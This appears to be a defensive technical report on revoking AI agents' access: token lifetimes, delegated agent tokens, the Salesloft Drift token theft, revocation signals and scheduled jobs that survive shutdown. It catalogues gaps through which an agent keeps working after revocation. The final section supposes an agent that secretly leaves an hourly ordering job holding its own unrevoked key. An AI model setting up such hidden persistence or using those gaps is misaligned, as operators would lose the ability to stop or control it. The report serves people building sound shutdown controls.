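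Some developers ask for longer-lasting access tokens so that users do not have to log in again. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* does not allow changes to the one-hour default on its Microsoft login system. If tokens lasted 8 hours and someone stole one, the ministry could not end the user's session until the 8 hours were up. The ministry tells developers to use refresh tokens instead, which it can revoke and which also save users from logging in again. Access tokens that lasted much less than an hour would further reduce the time a stolen token could be used, but they would have to be renewed more often.

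### How long refresh tokens last if nobody revokes them

Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default, or 24 hours for single-page applications (programs that run inside one web page) and apps whose users log in with a one-time code sent by email. Each time a program uses a refresh token, it receives a replacement. If the replacement lasts a further 90 days from when it is issued, an agent that runs every week can keep its access indefinitely, and only an idle agent will lose it.

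Google sets no fixed lifetime for ordinary accounts, according to a reply from its advertising API support team in *Refresh token expiration time* (2024). Several events can still end a token. Unified.to, which sells software for connecting to other companies' services, lists them from Google's documentation:

- The user revokes it.
- Nobody uses it for six months.
- It belongs to an app that is still in testing and open to outside users, in which case it lasts 7 days unless the app asks only for basic profile details.
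- The user changes the account's password, and the token includes permission to use Gmail.
- The same account and program already have 100 working refresh tokens. Google then invalidates the oldest without warning.

The password rule could mislead an employee who is trying to remove an agent. Changing the password cuts off an agent that reads Gmail, but not one that has permission only for the employee's files, because that agent's token has no Gmail permission. The limit of 100 refresh tokens also means that an employee who has reconnected the same agent several times may have several tokens that still work, so removing the program from the account is safer than revoking the one token the operator knows about.

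These rules matter for forgotten agents, such as those that Arrakis Security found had not run in 180 days. An ordinary Microsoft refresh token held by such an agent would have expired after 90 days, and a Google token would be close to its six-month limit. API keys without an expiry date would still work. Because some tokens will have expired, a count of the credentials that idle agents hold will overstate how many still work.

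### Browser sessions and temporary cloud sessions

A website usually recognises an agent's browser session by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request. After a password change, the agent needs the new password to log in again, but its existing session continues unless the website is designed to end it. Many sites do end it, or offer a button that logs out every device, but the operator has to find out which sites do.

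The same thing can happen when an employee logs in to a supplier's website through the firm's own login system. The firm's system confirms the employee's identity once, and the supplier's site then starts its own session. If the firm disables the account, nobody can use it to start a new session, but the existing one can continue until it times out or the firm's system sends the supplier a signal to end it.

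Programs that use cloud services often exchange a permanent key for a temporary session credential. This is generally good practice, because a thief who steals the temporary credential can use it only until it expires. But it complicates revocation, because a service that checks only the temporary credential will accept it until it expires, even if the original key has been deleted.

The 5 seconds that Leon measured for deleted Google service account keys do not cover tokens that a program had already obtained with those keys. A contributor to a Google forum thread, *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, says that an organisation can let some service accounts have temporary tokens that last up to 43,200 seconds (12 hours). If such a token does not depend on the key after its creation, an agent that obtained one at 08:59 could use it until 20:59, even if the operator deleted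 the key at 09:00. Removing the service account's permissions as well is safer, because a service that checks them will then refuse the token.

### Agents that pass tokens to other agents

An agent that delegates part of its job to another agent must also delegate some authority. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a traveller who gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. Atlas asks a flight agent, Skyway, to find and hold seats, with a limit of $1,500, and uses other agents for hotels and restaurants. An airline that receives Skyway's token can follow the chain of delegation back to the traveller and check that no agent has passed on more authority than it had.

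Atlas can get Skyway's token from a central authorization server through the OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard. South says this makes revocation simpler, but Atlas has to wait for the server each time it delegates. With offline formats such as Biscuits and Macaroons, Atlas makes the narrower token itself. This suits agents from different companies that share no server, but it makes revocation much harder.

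The airline can fully validate a token offline and still not know that the traveller has cancelled the trip. The traveller can withdraw Atlas's authority, but someone then has to notify every service that might receive a token derived from it. An operator with one agent and one mail service knows whom to notify, but this traveller may never have heard of Skyway and has no list of the airlines it is dealing with. Subramanian and Sengupta of Accenture Labs call revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" if services check tokens purely offline.

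They suggest tokens that last about 5 minutes, so that each agent has to keep renewing its authority. No token should outlast the one it came from. Otherwise Atlas could issue a new 5-minute token to Skyway just before its own expired, Skyway could do the same for a third agent, and so on. In a chain of four agents, the last could still be working almost 20 minutes after the traveller had revoked everything. With this rule, the whole chain stops within 5 minutes.

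Alternatively, the airline can check whether each token in the chain is still valid. The traveller can then cut off Atlas and everything below it, or Atlas can cut off Skyway alone, but the check takes longer with every additional agent. Subramanian and Sengupta also mention cryptographic accumulators, though they describe the cryptography as complex to manage. An accumulator is a short published value that represents all the valid tokens, and each token comes with a proof that it is among them. After a revocation, the issuer publishes a new value and the revoked token's proof fails.

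Subramanian and Sengupta think the extra time for an online check is worth it in most cases. That seems right for booking a flight, where the traveller would hardly notice another half-second. It is less clear for agents that make thousands of small requests, and the proposal includes no measurements of the delay.

### The Salesloft Drift case

In August 2025, an intruder used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from many companies. The companies had given the tokens to Drift, an AI chat agent that talked to potential customers on their websites. Drift belongs to Salesloft, a sales software company. Many of Drift's customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept their customer records. Drift stored the tokens for all these connections in its AWS cloud environment. The chat agent had not misbehaved, but Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that the intruder got into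 that environment and took the tokens.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) give Google's account of the dates in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company whose data the intruder copied, published its own timeline.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 August | The intruder starts using Drift's Salesforce tokens |
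| 9 August | The intruder uses tokens for another product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 17 August | The intruder copies Cloudflare's support cases |
| 18 August | The latest date that Google gives for misuse of the Salesforce tokens |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
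| 28 August | Google confirms that the intruder also had Drift Email tokens, and announces that it has revoked them |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, while Cloudflare refers to hundreds. Google's figure includes potential victims, so fewer companies may have lost data.

For most of the twelve days between the first known misuse and the mass revocation, nobody had ordered a revocation. Salesloft reported in its first notice that it detected the problem and revoked the connections on the same day. Neither company reports that anyone used the revoked Salesforce tokens afterwards. This is weak evidence that the revocation took effect quickly, because the intruder may already have finished; Cloudflare saw no activity after 17 August.

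The case also shows how much an intruder or a misbehaving agent can do within the limits worked out above. Copying the text of Cloudflare's support cases took just over three minutes. A mail or records service with a 5-minute cache could have let the copying finish even if somebody had revoked the token as it began.

Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens for every customer together, but Cloudflare did not hear about the revocation until three days later. In *When Your Agent Crosses Multiple Independent Systems, Who Vouches for It?*, Kolhe (2026), who works for the identity software company Okta, blames the lack of coordination between companies. Kolhe points to those three days and argues that every customer's system checked Drift's tokens in isolation, with no shared way to learn that they were compromised. The delay did not keep the tokens working, but Cloudflare lost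 time it needed to find out what the intruder had taken.

The Drift Email tokens support Kolhe's argument better. They gave access to Google accounts, so revoking the Salesforce tokens did not affect them. Google announced their revocation eight days later. A shared signal might have shortened that gap, but only if someone had suspected these tokens earlier. Salesloft initially thought that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

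Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, one service at a time. Salesloft could handle the OAuth connections centrally. It eventually replaced the client keys that Drift used to identify itself to other companies' authorization servers, and says this invalidated all the affected tokens.

Reconnecting too early was also a risk. When Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens, it asked customers to log in again and reauthorise Drift, which gave Drift new tokens. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Salesloft, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. Customers who reauthorised Drift promptly may therefore have put new tokens into a system that was not yet secure. There is no report that the intruder stole any of them, and Salesforce disabled the Drift connection while the investigation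 continued.

Revoking Drift's tokens could not protect other credentials in the data the intruder had already copied. Google's investigators concluded that the intruder was mainly looking for such credentials, including AWS access keys and passwords. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases, found 104 of its own API tokens that customers had pasted into messages, and replaced them all. It had also disabled Drift's user account and removed Salesloft's software and browser extensions from its systems, partly in case an old session still worked.

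## Revocation signals sent between services

The mail service can check the purchasing agent's access token by itself, which delays the effect of a revocation, or ask the issuer about every request, which adds traffic. As a compromise, the issuer can send the service a message when it revokes someone's access. The service can then keep checking tokens by itself and refuse any that a message covers.

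Microsoft sends revocation signals between services in Entra ID, the login system behind its business services. It first tried shorter token lifetimes but found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". Entra gives services no standard way to look up a token. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), published by the German security company ERNW, Microsoft considers a query for every request too resource-intensive.

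### How a signal travels

The OpenID Foundation publishes two standards for these messages. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) covers how companies send and receive them. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages about access, which can concern "human or robotic" users.

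Suppose the purchasing agent also uses a supplier's website, where it logged in through the firm's login system. The firm's system is the transmitter and the supplier's site is the receiver.

1. Well before any incident, the supplier's site asks the firm's system to open a stream and lists the types of event it wants. The firm's system replies with the types it will send, which may be fewer.
2. At 09:00 the operator revokes the agent's session. The firm's system creates a "session revoked" event, which identifies the session and can give the time and the reason, and signs it.
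3. With push delivery, the firm's system sends the event to an address that the supplier has provided. With poll delivery, the supplier's site asks for new events at intervals. If it asks once a minute, polling adds up to a minute to the propagation delay.
4. The supplier's site checks the signature against the firm's public key and works out which of its sessions match the event.
5. The site passes the revocation to every gateway that checks sessions, and each gateway refuses the agent's next request.

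The fourth step determines who else loses access. An event can name a user, a device, a session or a combination of these, and it matches every value of anything it leaves out. An event that names only the employee whose account the agent borrows therefore ends all of that employee's sessions at the supplier. To keep the employee signed in, the event has to name the agent's session, which must be separate from the employee's.

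An event can include both the time of the revocation and the time the transmitter issued the event, so the receiver can calculate part of the delay. In one of Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's invented examples, the two times are 168 seconds apart.

Events can also go missing. A transmitter that pauses a stream, for maintenance for instance, should hold events and send them later, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow it to drop some. If it disables the stream, it holds none. A receiver that has had no events for a week can't tell whether the stream has broken or nobody has revoked anything, so the standard lets it request a test event. The test checks only delivery, not whether the gateways act on the events they receive.

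### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation (CAE), is the best-documented deployment. It became generally available in January 2022, and Microsoft says it is based on the OpenID profile.

Suppose the purchasing agent reads mail in Exchange Online through an employee's account. An administrator revokes all of the employee's refresh tokens, and Entra sends an event to Exchange. When the agent next presents its access token, Exchange finds the event and refuses the request, even though the token has not expired. The refusal includes a "claim challenge", a signal for the agent's software to discard the token and request a new one from Entra. Entra then requires the employee to log in again.

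That stops an agent that needs a person to log it in. An agent with its own stored secret could log in and carry on, so the operator also has to disable its account.

Coverage depends heavily on the kind of identity the agent uses. In Entra, a program's own identity is called a service principal. The right-hand column comes from Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*.

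| | Agent using an employee's account | Agent with its own service principal |
|---|---|---|
| Events that end access early | Disabling or deleting the account; changing or resetting its password; turning on multifactor authentication; revoking all its refresh tokens; a finding of high risk | Disabling or deleting the service principal; a finding of high risk |
| Services in the main documentation | Exchange Online, SharePoint Online, Teams, Microsoft Graph | Microsoft Graph only |
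| Identities left out | Guest accounts | Managed identities (service principals whose credentials Microsoft's cloud looks after) |

An agent with its own service principal is covered if it reads mail through Microsoft Graph, a shared interface to mail, files and other Microsoft data, but not if it connects to Exchange directly. The service principal must also belong to a line-of-business application, one that an organisation runs for its own work.

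Deleting an agent's identity may not immediately end the access it has on a user's behalf. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a 2024 test in which Vasil Michev deleted the service principal of a program that was working on a user's behalf. The program's CAE token kept working for up to 24 hours after it was issued. Michev never found out why, and Microsoft may have changed the behaviour since. One possible explanation is that deletion ends only the tokens a program obtained under its own identity, not those it obtained for a user. Until Microsoft clarifies this, an operator whose agent works through an employee's account should revoke the employee's sessions too.

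Since August 2026, Microsoft has promoted a quicker way to revoke access for suspect programs. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator can trigger revocation by marking a service principal as compromised. A separate access policy then has to block it from logging in again. Revocation can also interrupt legitimate programs, and SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* warns customers that a long-running import will fail if somebody disables its service principal partway through.

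### Delay and coverage in practice

Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but states that events can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. ERNW timed revocations at the four documented services, measuring each combination of service and event three times. Most revocations at SharePoint and Teams took effect within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange was the slowest and often took up to 5 minutes, even after an administrator had explicitly revoked the user's tokens. Graph varied from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Three measurements are too few to establish a maximum, and ERNW sent a request only every 10 seconds, but all these times are far shorter than an hour.

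In every trial, a rule allowing access only from a firm's own network addresses took effect with no measurable delay. According to Microsoft, the service already holds a copy of the address rules and checks them itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a message. The result is therefore weak evidence that the signalling mechanism is sound, although ERNW interprets it that way. The rule still helps against a copied token used outside the firm's network, but not against an agent misbehaving inside it.

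If the operator removes the agent's account from a group that has access to certain files, or edits an access policy, the change can take up to a day to reach the services. In urgent cases, Microsoft advises revoking the user's sessions as well. If an administrator disables an employee's account to stop an agent, then realises this was a mistake and immediately re-enables it, Exchange typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognise the account.

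ERNW requested tokens for Microsoft's own services and checked them for the marker that shows CAE support. Of the 740 services whose tokens it could read, 33 (about 4.5%) had the marker. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, where firms store keys and passwords, did not. Mail and document services are among the 33, so coverage is better than the percentage suggests for an agent that mostly handles mail and documents, but the gap is serious for one that manages cloud servers.

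Microsoft continues to add support for continuous access evaluation (CAE) to its services. Wong (2025), a Microsoft product manager, announced support in Azure DevOps, where access could previously last up to an hour after an account was disabled. Microsoft's *Power Platform* (2026), a notice from August 2026, announced CAE for the business database Dataverse, but only for interactive user logins, which leaves out agents that run unattended.

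Even when a service supports CAE, the agent's software must request a CAE token and be able to handle a claim challenge. ERNW found that Microsoft's own programs regularly requested ordinary tokens instead. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that over 30 days in the author's small organisation, CAE tokens appeared in logins to only three applications. Entra's login records show whether each login used a CAE token, so an operator can check an agent's coverage before an emergency.

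### Longer tokens in return for the signal

A CAE token can last up to 28 hours, so an agent that runs all month would need about 26 of them, compared with about 720 one-hour tokens. With fewer renewals, a fault in the login system is less likely to interrupt the agent's work. Microsoft argues that expiry no longer has to limit the damage, because critical events end access when necessary.

Graslie argues in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that a long-lived token the issuer can cancel is safer than a short-lived one it can't. This is right as long as the revocation signal works, but if it fails, the agent may keep its access for more than a day.

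A rough calculation shows how reliable the signal has to be. Suppose the operator revokes access at a random moment in the token's life. With a one-hour token and no signal, access lasts another 30 minutes on average. With a 28-hour token, it lasts 5 minutes if the signal works (taking ERNW's slow result for Exchange) and 14 hours on average if it doesn't. If the signal fails with probability *p*, the two arrangements are equal when

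5(1 − *p*) + 840*p* = 30,

which gives a *p* of about 3%. If the signal takes Microsoft's full 15 minutes, the break-even point falls to just under 2%. ERNW measured how long signals took, not how often they failed, so its results can't settle which side of the line CAE is on. Failures here also include human ones, such as an operator who removes a permission and wrongly assumes that this counts as a critical event.

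Averages also don't show the worst case, which goes from 1 hour to 28. For an agent that can spend money or delete files, the worst case probably matters more than the average.

Firms do not have to accept longer-lived tokens in return for the revocation signal. Only 7 of the 33 services that ERNW identified issued such tokens, and the others combined the signal with ordinary lifetimes of 60 to 90 minutes. Where a service does issue longer-lived tokens, an administrator can restore the ordinary lifetime by setting a sign-in frequency, a rule on how often users must log in again. Any interval has this effect, so the administrator can choose a long one to avoid frequent logins. Combining the signal with ordinary lifetimes seems better for most agents, since software can renew a token every hour without anyone noticing.

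### Accepting a revocation and completing it

A "session revoked" event reports that a session has been revoked, and the receiver may decide how to respond. The Global Token Revocation draft instead describes a command that one company, such as the firm's login provider, sends to another company's authorization server to revoke a user's tokens. The server must also make the user log in again before it issues new ones. If it does not recognise the user, it returns an error, which alerts an operator who has named the wrong account.

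In the IETF draft, a success reply means that the server has accepted the request and revocation has begun. Some tokens may still work when the reply arrives. The server may also report success without ever revoking the access tokens, since the draft makes revoking them optional.

The draft adds an optional second message, a "session revoked" event, which the server can send back to whoever gave the order once it has revoked all the user's tokens. The company that received the command then acts as transmitter, reversing the usual direction. An operator who needs to know when revocation has finished could wait for this event before reconnecting other systems. The event would reflect only the issuer's records, so it would not show that every gateway had begun refusing the tokens.

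Aaron Parecki of Okta wrote the draft as an individual submission, and it expired at the end of August 2026. The IETF lists it as having no formal standing in its standards process. Companies can still implement it, but a customer can't assume that a supplier has done so.

### The standards and their adoption in 2026

The OpenID Foundation approved the signalling framework and the access profile as final specifications in September 2025, together with a third standard for account risks. All three are closed to further revision, according to Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real-time digital identity security signals*, so developers can build on them without worrying that the format will change.

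Two products that follow final standards may still not work together, because much in those standards is optional. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0*, a July 2026 draft (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), lists minimum features, including signatures on all events and support for test events. A product must handle at least one of three uses: ended sessions, changed credentials, or devices that no longer meet a firm's security rules. Two products could therefore both comply and have no use in common. The draft also sets no deadline for acting on an event.

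The OpenID Foundation names Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies that have adopted the protocols, but it has an interest in showing progress and does not say how much of each company's business the protocols cover. SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes a transmitter that sends session revocations when an employee's status changes. Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server, has an experimental transmitter. Microsoft's system is publicly documented in the most detail, but ERNW found no public way for another company's service to join it.

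### Services that get no signal, and services that ignore it

These schemes don't cover most of what the operator has to shut down at 09:00. The access profile's list of credential types includes passwords and certificates but not API keys, although two companies can agree to add other types. The subscription's seller has no reason to open a stream with the firm's login system, and the nightly job may not use a login at all.

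A firm can extend revocation to services that don't receive signals by routing traffic to them through a gateway that does. Microsoft sells one called Global Secure Access. Revoking the agent's token for the gateway stops the agent from reaching any service through it. This works only for traffic that has to pass through the gateway, because an agent with an API key and another route to the service can still use the key.

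A service inside the scheme may also receive an event and not act on it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide whether to treat events as information or as commands. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) produced cases in which gateways kept accepting an agent's calls after a receiver had acknowledged and stored the revocation.

One reason to leave receivers some discretion is that if every receiver had to obey every event, anyone who took over a firm's login system could log its whole staff out of every supplier and service at once. The Global Token Revocation draft, which requires receivers to obey, acknowledges this danger and recommends giving each caller a credential that can only revoke. Another reason is that a supplier might want a person to look at an event before it cuts off a customer in the middle of a large order.

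The firm needs to know in advance which suppliers will enforce its revocation signals, but the protocol does not provide that information. The firm can use its contracts to require suppliers to enforce the signals within a set time, then check by revoking a test agent's session and continuing to send harmless requests until the supplier refuses them. For suppliers that won't agree to enforce the signals, short token lifetimes are safer.

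## Scheduled jobs and triggers

The scheduler will still start the purchasing agent's nightly job, no matter what the operator revoked at 09:00 that day. How much the job can do depends on the account it runs under and the credentials it uses, and neither has to be the agent's own.

### The parts of a scheduled job

The stored instruction usually consists of a time and either a command or a prompt for an AI model. Many schedulers use the time format of cron, the scheduler that comes with most Unix and Linux systems. In this format, "0 2 * * *" means 02:00 every day.

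OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its scheduler is part of the gateway, a program that also connects the agent to chat apps and tools. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the gateway keeps scheduled jobs in a database, so they survive a restart. Ending the agent's conversation and rebooting the computer therefore does not remove them.

A scheduled task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, belongs to one person's account, and Anthropic notes that anything the task does through connected services appears as that person's action. Code changes carry their GitHub name, and Slack messages come from their account. An operator who searches Slack for traces of the agent may find only messages that a colleague seems to have written.

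The credentials may belong to that person, to the agent or to the job alone. Claude Code gives a new task all the user's connectors (links to services such as Slack and Google Drive) unless the user removes some. A task that only needs to read a stock list may therefore also be able to post messages.

| Part of the job | Does removing the agent remove it? |
|---|---|
| Stored instruction | Only if the scheduler links the job to the agent |
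| Scheduler | No, unless it is part of the agent's own software and the operator shuts that down |
| Identity | Only if the job runs under the agent's own account |
| Credentials | Only those that the job shares with the agent |

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents that firms build, links each scheduled job to its agent. According to Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, archiving an agent also archives its schedule. If somebody deletes the agent instead, the scheduler archives the schedule when the job is next due.

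Changing the agent is less effective than removing it. A schedule in Managed Agents keeps running the same version of its agent even after the agent changes. If the operator responds to bad behaviour by rewriting the agent's instructions, scheduled runs will follow the old instructions until somebody updates the schedule.

### Clocks, events and retries

An operator at least knows roughly when to expect the next run of a job that runs by the clock. Anthropic delays each scheduled run on Managed Agents by up to 15% of the interval, with a maximum of 9 minutes, to spread out the load, so an hourly job due at 10:00 may start at 10:09. GitHub also delays scheduled jobs at busy times and sometimes drops them. An empty log at 10:01 is therefore poor evidence that a job is no longer scheduled.

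Jobs triggered by events are harder to predict. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can start a task when a Gmail message arrives, when somebody posts in a Slack channel or when a developer proposes a change on GitHub. Together, a user's event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. If the purchasing agent had left behind a task triggered by suppliers' emails, a supplier who replied at 09:05 would start it without knowing about the revocation.

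Some triggers have their own credentials. A Claude Code task can have a web address that another program calls to start a run, using a token that works only for that task. Revoking the agent's other credentials doesn't affect this token, which may be stored in a monitoring system that another team runs. Deleting the token takes effect immediately.

Turning off an agent's schedule may leave its other triggers active. In OpenClaw, disabling the scheduler stops the regular wake-ups in which the agent looks for work, but events and people can still wake it, according to *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for the August 2026 version. Incoming web requests have a separate switch and token, according to the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*. Pausing a schedule in Managed Agents similarly stops the timed runs, but people and programs can still start a run on demand.

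When a recurring OpenClaw job fails, the gateway retries it automatically. It waits 30 seconds after the first failure, then 1 minute, 5 minutes, 15 minutes and finally an hour between attempts. Since the August version, it turns the job off after ten failures in a row.

Suppose a script that OpenClaw runs every minute uses one of Google's older API keys, and the operator deletes the key at 09:00. If Google refuses the key at once, the script tries again at about 09:01, 09:02, 09:07 and 09:22. In Aikido's trials, deleted keys of this type worked intermittently for up to 23 minutes, so any of those attempts might succeed, and one success resets the count of failures. If every attempt fails, the tenth failure comes at about 14:22. A nightly job that retries only at its usual time would reach its tenth failure nine nights after its first.

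### What pausing and deleting do

Cron keeps a list of jobs for each user and runs each job as that user. Deleting a line from the list stops future runs, but a command that cron has already started keeps running. Killing the agent doesn't change the list. Whether disabling the user's account stops the jobs depends on the system and on how the administrator disabled it, so deleting the lines as well is safer.

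OpenClaw's documentation includes advice for people who start the agent from the system's own cron. These cron entries do not appear in OpenClaw's job list, and turning off OpenClaw's scheduler does not remove them.

| Scheduler | Where it keeps jobs | Effect on future runs | Effect on a run in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cron | Files on the computer | Deleting the line stops them | None |
| OpenClaw | A database on the computer | Disabling or removing the job stops them | Stops it, since August 2026 |
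| Claude Code | Anthropic's cloud | Pausing or deleting the task stops them | Anthropic does not specify |
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic's cloud | Pausing stops timed runs; archiving ends the schedule for good | None when somebody pauses; not specified for archiving |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's cloud | Pausing or deleting the task stops them | OpenAI does not specify |

In the two cases marked "does not specify", the operator should open the run and stop it there rather than assume that deleting the task stopped it.

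Deleting a job can also fail to stop it. In *Deleted automations continue to run jobs*, 9val (2025) reported that several deleted jobs on FME Flow, a data-processing server, kept running even after the whole machine was restarted. Someone replied on the forum that this might be a bug. This is one user's report, and the user had probably not stopped every job before deleting it, but it is a reason to check whether a deleted job runs at its next scheduled time instead of relying on the job list.

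A list of scheduled jobs can make a stopped job look live or omit one that could be restarted. According to Anthropic's *Deployments*, the technical reference for Managed Agents, an archived schedule has the status "active", and the operator has to check a separate archive date to see that it is archived. A paused schedule still shows the next few times it would run if somebody resumed it. OpenClaw leaves disabled jobs out of its list by default, so an operator checking for jobs that somebody could switch back on has to request the full list. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, an administrator can remove any job on a gateway, whoever created it.

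The operator also has to find every list of scheduled jobs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its automations separate from ChatGPT's tasks. Claude Code can schedule work on the user's own computer as well as in the cloud. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may also create a weekly update that the user never requested.

### Disconnecting a service or closing the account

An employee may try to stop a job by disconnecting a service it uses. If the GitHub connection is missing when a Claude Code task is due, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns off. If the employee reconnects GitHub within that time, perhaps for an unrelated project, the task resumes automatically. OpenClaw handles a comparable case more cautiously. Archiving a conversation disables the jobs tied to it, and they stay off after the conversation is restored until somebody enables them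 again.

If an employee disconnects Slack from a Claude Code task, the task can go on using its other connectors. Its history won't show that anything changed, because Anthropic marks a run as successful if the session ends without a reported failure, even when a connector was missing.

In Managed Agents, the operator can cut off all of a job's credentials at once, because the keys are in a vault outside the agent. The agent receives only a placeholder, and Anthropic's servers attach the real key to requests to approved addresses. If the operator changes a key in the vault, running sessions use the new value on their next call, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. If the operator archives the vault, the next scheduled run fails and the schedule pauses.

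Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies what happens to scheduled tasks when an account is closed. The tasks probably stop, since they run through the account and count against its limits, and Anthropic puts tasks on hold while a subscription is paused. Deleting them before closing the account takes a minute and removes the doubt. In an emergency, the owner of a business account can turn off Claude Code's scheduled tasks for everyone in the organisation, but this also stops useful ones.

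OpenAI advises users to delete any shared links to their tasks before they delete an account. A colleague who opens such a link can create a separate copy of the task, which runs with the colleague's own connections. Deleting the original task and the link does not delete the copy. If the purchasing agent's nightly task was shared, the operator may have to ask colleagues whether they copied it.

### Jobs that stop when their owner leaves

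Many jobs are much less durable than this. In Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office work, a job is called a flow. A flow can fail after its owner leaves the firm if it uses connections tied to that person's account, according to Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization*. According to Oracle's *What happens to processes scheduled by a user who is no longer here?*, the recurring jobs of an inactive or locked user do not run. Oracle recommends cancelling them for security reasons and scheduling new ones if anybody still needs them.

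A scheduled job on GitHub has an "actor", the user in whose name it runs. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* explains that the job keeps running in that person's name after they are removed from the organisation that owns the code. This applies both to ordinary GitHub accounts and to accounts that a firm manages through its own login system. With a managed account, the firm can stop the job by deprovisioning, or closing, the account. An administrator who only takes a departing contractor off the organisation's list of members may reasonably but wrongly think this has ended the contractor's jobs.

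GitHub also disables scheduled jobs in a public repository (a project's store of code) after 60 days without activity. This stops jobs in abandoned projects, but the rule doesn't cover private repositories, where most firms keep their code. If a job saves its results to the repository every night, that probably counts as activity and prevents GitHub from disabling the job.

If a colleague with permission to change the code edits the schedule of a deactivated job, GitHub reactivates the job and makes that colleague its actor, so the job now runs under their name.

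These rules are good evidence that some forgotten jobs eventually stop, but they help the purchasing agent's operator less because they respond to a person leaving or a project becoming inactive. When an operator cuts off an agent, the employee whose account the job uses is normally still at work. The account is active and the connections are valid, so a Power Automate flow or a GitHub job that the agent set up in the employee's name would keep running.

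### Why firms move jobs to service accounts

Firms mostly regard it as a fault when a scheduled job stops because it has lost its owner. Microsoft's advice on orphaned flows shows administrators how to find flows without a valid owner and assign new owners to keep them running. A user of the code-hosting service GitLab asked it for a way to transfer job schedules between owners, because a schedule breaks when a firm deactivates its creator's account. ArjanFraaij described the same failure in *Change user that runs the scheduled pipeline (SPN)*, a post on a forum for Microsoft's data service Fabric, and asked whether a service principal could run the schedule instead.

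A service principal, like any service account, belongs to a program, so a job that uses it doesn't depend on an employee who might resign, change teams or reset a password. Firms can also give it only the permissions that one job needs, which is safer than giving the job all of an employee's permissions. Some companies have gone further and stopped tying schedules to a person at all. In *Schedules no longer need a user*, Harriet announced that Buildkite, a service that builds and tests software, would detach its remaining schedules from users in January 2020. CircleCI's *Scheduled Pipeline Not Running When Using the Scheduled Actor* describes a similar identity that belongs to the system rather than to a registered user.

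These fixes are sensible for the problem the firms had, but they also remove one of the few things that used to end a forgotten job without anyone having to remember it. When a job stops too early, the firm finds out within a day or so, because somebody notices that a report is missing. A job that runs too long may produce no complaint, so firms tend to fix the jobs that stop early and leave the others running.

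A job that stores a credential can keep working after its creator's account is deleted, even without a service account. In CloudBees CD, another tool for releasing software, a credential still works after the user who created it is deleted, according to CloudBees' *What Happens When a User is Deleted?*. The deleted user's permissions also stay on record, and a new user with the same username gets them.

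A firm can keep the advantages of a service account if it also records a person responsible for each job. When that person leaves, the job keeps running, but the firm has to either assign a new owner or delete it. The record helps only if the owner remembers the job. Microsoft's example script for finding orphaned flows checks whether at least one owner still exists, so it wouldn't flag a flow whose four co-owners have all forgotten it.

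### An hourly job with its own key

Suppose the purchasing agent has also set up a job that the operator doesn't know about. Every hour, the job checks a supplier's prices and orders any part whose price has fallen below a set level. It runs under a service account and has its own API key with no expiry date.

At 09:00 the operator revokes every credential on the agent's record. At 10:00 the scheduler starts the job, which presents its own key, which is not on that record, and the supplier's system accepts the key and the order. The same thing happens at 11:00. How fast the supplier acts on revocations makes no difference because nobody has revoked this key, so the revocation latency is entirely the time it takes somebody to find the job.

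The job runs 24 times a day, or 8,760 times a year. If the firm reviews its scheduled jobs every 90 days, and the revocation falls at a random point between reviews, the job continues for another 45 days on average. That is 1,080 runs, each of which could place an order. A bill or an unexpected delivery might expose the job sooner.

The automatic safeguards in the schedulers above don't help much, because most of them respond to failure and this job succeeds every time. OpenClaw turns off a job after ten failed runs, Claude Code after three days without GitHub access, and Managed Agents when a vault or environment is gone. ChatGPT may pause inactive tasks, but an hourly job that places orders is not inactive.

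A spending limit might not stop a scheduled job either. Managed Agents lets the operator set a budget, but the budget applies to each run separately. With a limit of $20 a run, an hourly job could spend up to $480 a day on the model, not counting the parts it orders, without exceeding its budget.

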